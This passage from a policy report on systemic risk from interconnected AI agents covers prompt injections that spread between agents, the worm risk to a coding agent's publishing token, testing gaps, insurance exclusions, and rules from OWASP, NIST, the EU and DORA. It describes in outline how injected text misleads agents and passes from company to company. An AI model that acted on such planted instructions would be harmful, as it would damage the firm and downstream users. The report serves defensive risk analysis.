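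| Coding agent | It can propose changes but can't publish them, and it waits three days before installing new package versions | Slower releases and security fixes |
| Package registry | A person approves each new version of the firm's own package | A few minutes per release |

The email assistant might still follow the supplier's request and write a few dates in the wrong order. The form would keep the request out of the customer records, so nothing would prompt the database assistant to file a ticket. If a ticket appeared anyway, the coding agent could only propose the change, and a person would see it before anyone outside the firm could download it. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for coding agents, in which they can run tests and prepare a draft but can't put code into production.

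The firm would also have to treat the registry's emails as untrusted, because they can include text that strangers wrote in package descriptions. None of these changes would help much if the provider had an outage, or if all three assistants misread an order in the same way. A limit on order size could catch a mistaken order for 100 desks instead of 10, but not one for 12.

Of these changes, keeping the publishing token away from the coding agent would do the most to limit a systemic failure. It closes the widest route by which a failure could spread from the firm to other companies. It would also protect the token from a worm like Shai-Hulud if the agent installed an infected package. Each release would take the firm a little more work, though most of the benefit would go to people outside the firm who use its package.

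## Who can act on a risk that no single firm controls?

The furniture firm can have a person approve each new version of its package, but a bad version would do most of its harm to companies the firm has never dealt with. So the firm's owner could sensibly decide that the approvals aren't worth the trouble, even though they would leave everyone as a whole better off.

### Why a sensible firm does too little

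Suppose, with invented figures, that approving releases costs the firm $2,000 a year in staff time and eliminates a 1% annual chance that the coding agent publishes something harmful. A harmful release would cost the firm $50,000 and each of the 400 companies that use the package $5,000.

| | Loss from a harmful release | Average saving per year from approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture firm | $50,000 | $500 |
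| 400 users of the package | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Everyone | $2,050,000 | $20,500 |

The firm would spend $2,000 to save itself $500, so it skips the approvals. Everyone together loses $18,500 a year as a result.

The users could pay for the approvals themselves. If all 400 paid $5 each, they would cover the cost, and each would save an average of $50. But each would save the same $50 if only the other 399 paid, and a company that uses 500 packages would have to make 500 such arrangements, mostly with firms it has never heard of.

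Courts could instead make the firm pay for the damage. This works only if the victims can trace their losses to the firm and the firm has the money. If it owns $150,000 in total, it can't lose more than that, so the approvals save it at most $1,500 a year on average, which is still less than they cost.

A model provider or a package registry has a better incentive to act, because more of the people it would protect are its own customers, but it still has little reason to care about losses further down the chain.

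### What tests of single products miss

*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the security company Adversa AI, gives an invented example with two agents. One raises prices when stock is low, and the other orders less stock when prices are high because it assumes demand has fallen. The pricing agent misreads 1,100 items in stock as 1,000 and raises the price slightly. The other agent then cuts its order, which soon causes a real shortage. After ten rounds, the price has gone from $100 to $298 and orders have fallen by 76%. The price rose by an average of about 12% a round, and each agent did what its designers intended, so a test of either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

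Gradient Institute recommends testing groups of agents, first in simulations and then in closely monitored pilots, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. An organisation that owns all of its agents can run these tests.

Testing products from different companies together is much harder, partly because there are so many combinations. A hundred products form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and their makers keep changing them. Testing the barriers between products therefore makes more sense than testing every combination. For example, a test could check whether a form keeps out stray instructions.

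### What each actor can do now

Providers can update a hosted model for every customer at once. They can also publish what they find, as OpenAI did with its self-replicating injections, though other companies would probably learn more from success rates than from examples alone.

Framework makers choose the defaults. If OpenClaw's developers turned its sandbox on by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, they would protect owners who never look at their settings. Some owners would complain about lost changes, but the new default may be the easiest large improvement available.

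Registries can remove a package for everyone and delay automatic updates to new versions. Skill marketplaces could do the same and have someone review popular skills. Neither can recall text that agents have already copied into mailboxes and customer records.

Large buyers can refuse to sign a contract unless an agent runs in isolation and comes with an exit plan, a tested way to change supplier or manage without one. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, warns against agents that use a person's login, hold keys that rarely expire or have more access than their task needs. Buyers can also ask about these problems. The furniture firm is too small to negotiate such terms, but it benefits if the supplier gives every customer the same product.

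### Which rules already exist?

The non-profit OWASP (2025), which publishes free guidance on software security, comes closest to naming the problem. More than 100 people helped write its list of ten security risks for agents, which includes cascading failures as ASI08. Adversa AI quotes the category as covering the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". In an example from Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026), a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept its finding, and together they shut down parts of a healthy network. ASI08 covers faults that spread from one system to another, so it doesn't include an outage that stops ten thousand unconnected programs.

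NIST has several projects on agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) describes a programme that mostly supports standards written by industry. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how to identify agents, limit their access and track where their data comes from. The project would start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. That first stage would cover the furniture firm's three assistants but not the coding agents elsewhere that download its package.

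NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST proposes overlays for five uses, including systems with many agents, but has so far offered an outline only for predictive AI. NIST (2026) is also taking comments until 18 December on a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and defences against them.

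In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. It recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels and building ways to stop agents quickly. But it is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and a footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. An outbreak of a self-replicating prompt injection would therefore normally fall outside the definition, however far it spread, though it would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

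The EU's AI Act is binding, but it uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from this report. Article 3 limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, providers of models with these capabilities have had to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

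A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, mentions self-replicating models, the effects of interaction and tool use, and events that set off a chain reaction. A provider could therefore reasonably include contagion between agents in its assessment. But an outage or a mistake about dates doesn't fit the definition well, because neither requires any special capability. The systemic-risk duties also don't apply to a package registry or to a firm that connects three assistants.

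Finance has stricter rules for suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to have exit plans for the most important ones. EU authorities can also supervise suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI company. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created similar powers, which the Treasury had not yet used by April 2026.

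| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Does it reach links between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ASI08 | No | Anyone who builds or runs agents | Yes |
| NIST's proposed identity project | No | Enterprises that use agents | Only inside one enterprise at first |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Mainly developers and testers of very capable agents | Partly, through limits on communication |
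| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Providers of the most capable models | Only if the provider's risk assessment includes them |
| DORA | Yes | Financial firms and their critical suppliers in the EU | No, it covers contracts and services |
| UK rules on critical suppliers | Yes, for designated suppliers | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | No, they cover services |

The voluntary OWASP list is the only instrument that deals directly with failures spreading between agents. The binding rules apply to particular companies, and none makes anyone responsible for a chain that runs through several.

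### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurance could in principle fix the furniture firm's incentives. If the firm were liable for the full $2,050,000 and an insurer covered it, the insurer would charge at least $20,500 a year for the 1% risk. The insurer could discount most of that premium if the firm approved releases, and the firm would then spend the $2,000.

Losses that share a cause are harder to insure. An insurer that covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be between $7 million and $13 million. If they all come from one shared component that fails on average once a century, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the component fails. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs access to far more money.

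Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two firms' losses would make the yearly total vary about ten times as much as it would if the losses were independent, by the formula used earlier for averaging models' errors. Past claims are also a poor guide to the risk, because if the component has a 1% chance of failing each year, there is a 78% chance that it will go 25 years without failing.

An insurer can handle one very large claim more easily than many claims at once, because the policy limits what it has to pay and it can pass part of the risk to other insurers. When a shared component fails, those other insurers have thousands of claims too. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one company's AI failure, but not a flaw in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

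Insurers have responded partly with exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one that removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, among other things, from a general liability policy. If the furniture firm's policy had this exclusion and the email assistant's advice on assembling a bookcase led to a customer being hurt, the firm might have to pay the claim itself.

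Some exclusions are broader. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. All three of the firm's assistants use generative AI, so little of what they do would be reliably covered.

The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers exclude AI risks partly because AI systems are opaque, losses are hard to model and the harm could be systemic. The worry about systemic harm is reasonable, but the exclusions also remove cover for ordinary, isolated mistakes, which insurers are good at handling, and remove insurers' reason to demand better controls.

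It is too early to know how common the exclusions will become. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing them with regulators, but that their use might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach. Policies that don't mention AI are not necessarily safer for the customer. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a think tank's warning that the omission could lead to disputed claims.

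An insurer could exclude fewer losses by covering isolated failures in full and capping its total payout for any single event. Governments could also share the largest losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. That would keep cover available, but if the government charged too little for its support, firms and insurers would again have less reason to prevent losses.

### Identities, reports, inventories and drills

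Many agents act under a person's login, so when an assistant changes an order, the records show that an employee did it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever runs it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes much the same for businesses. The furniture firm could then see which assistant wrote a note and suspend that assistant without locking out an employee.

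Identifying agents is harder between organisations than within one. NIST points out that a company may be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the agent has the customer's password. Even the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Identifying a note's author also wouldn't stop the supplier's request about dates. The firm's own email assistant wrote the note in the customer's file, so the database assistant would identify the author correctly and still be misled. Tracking where the text originally came from, which Booth and colleagues include in their proposal, would help more.

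Each firm sees only its own case, but shared incident reports can show that many firms have the same problem. If a prompt injection reaches 200 companies in a day and only 5% of them report it, whoever collects the reports would still receive ten reports of the same event. For this to work, someone must collect the reports, and companies must know who is responsible for reporting. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists both information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

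The AI Act's reporting duty would often come too late to give a warning, because a serious incident under the Act involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA define a category for near-misses, in which a control incident nearly happened. A similar category for prompt injections that crossed from one company to another without doing damage would give defenders more time.

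Authorities could extend DORA's registers to other industries to measure shared dependencies. The registers would miss a good deal, though, because they list contracts, and a firm can install a free library such as LiteLLM without signing one. Sotiropoulos recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. If software vendors had to supply one, the furniture firm could find out whether its second provider's model reached it through the same library as its first provider's.

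An inventory shows who depends on what, but not what happens when everyone switches providers at once. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, which most organisations would run alone. In a joint drill, 40 banks might discover that they had all chosen the same backup provider, which had room for only 12 of them. A regulator could learn this more easily by collecting the banks' exit plans and adding up the capacity they assume. A live drill would still help find overloads that nobody had predicted, like those that prolonged several of the 2025 and 2026 outages.

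Incident reports and inventories could probably start soonest, because neither requires companies to rebuild their software. Agent identities would take longer but would make the reports more useful, since an investigator could trace an instruction from one company's agent to another's.

### Cost, secrecy and centralisation

Small firms could reasonably object to the cost. In the furniture firm's case, approvals are worth $2,000 a year to all the package's users combined only if more than 30 companies use it. With 20 users, approvals would save an average of $1,500. Requiring them for every package would therefore be wasteful, but a registry could require them for popular ones. In 2022, the npm registry similarly required two-factor login for the maintainers of its 100 most depended-on packages before extending the rule to others.

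Companies also have good reasons to keep their dependencies and incidents secret. A list of 2,000 firms that rely on one poorly maintained library would be very useful to an attacker, and an incident report could lead to a lawsuit. An authority could keep the details confidential and publish only totals, although its database would need protection. Aviation has dealt fairly well with the fear of punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report their own unintentional mistakes.

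Centralisation is the hardest objection to answer, because several of these measures could create new common causes of failure. If every agent had to prove its identity to one global service, an outage there could stop them all, just as a fault in one internal service disrupted three OpenAI products in July. Whoever ran the service could also decide whose agents were allowed to work. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can use such power.

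A common format with many issuers would reduce this danger. Websites already prove their identity this way, with certificates from many organisations. But one careless issuer can vouch for an impostor, so someone has to check the issuers. Other measures don't need a central service. For example, a sandbox that is on by default runs on each owner's computer and would keep working even if the project that wrote it shut down.
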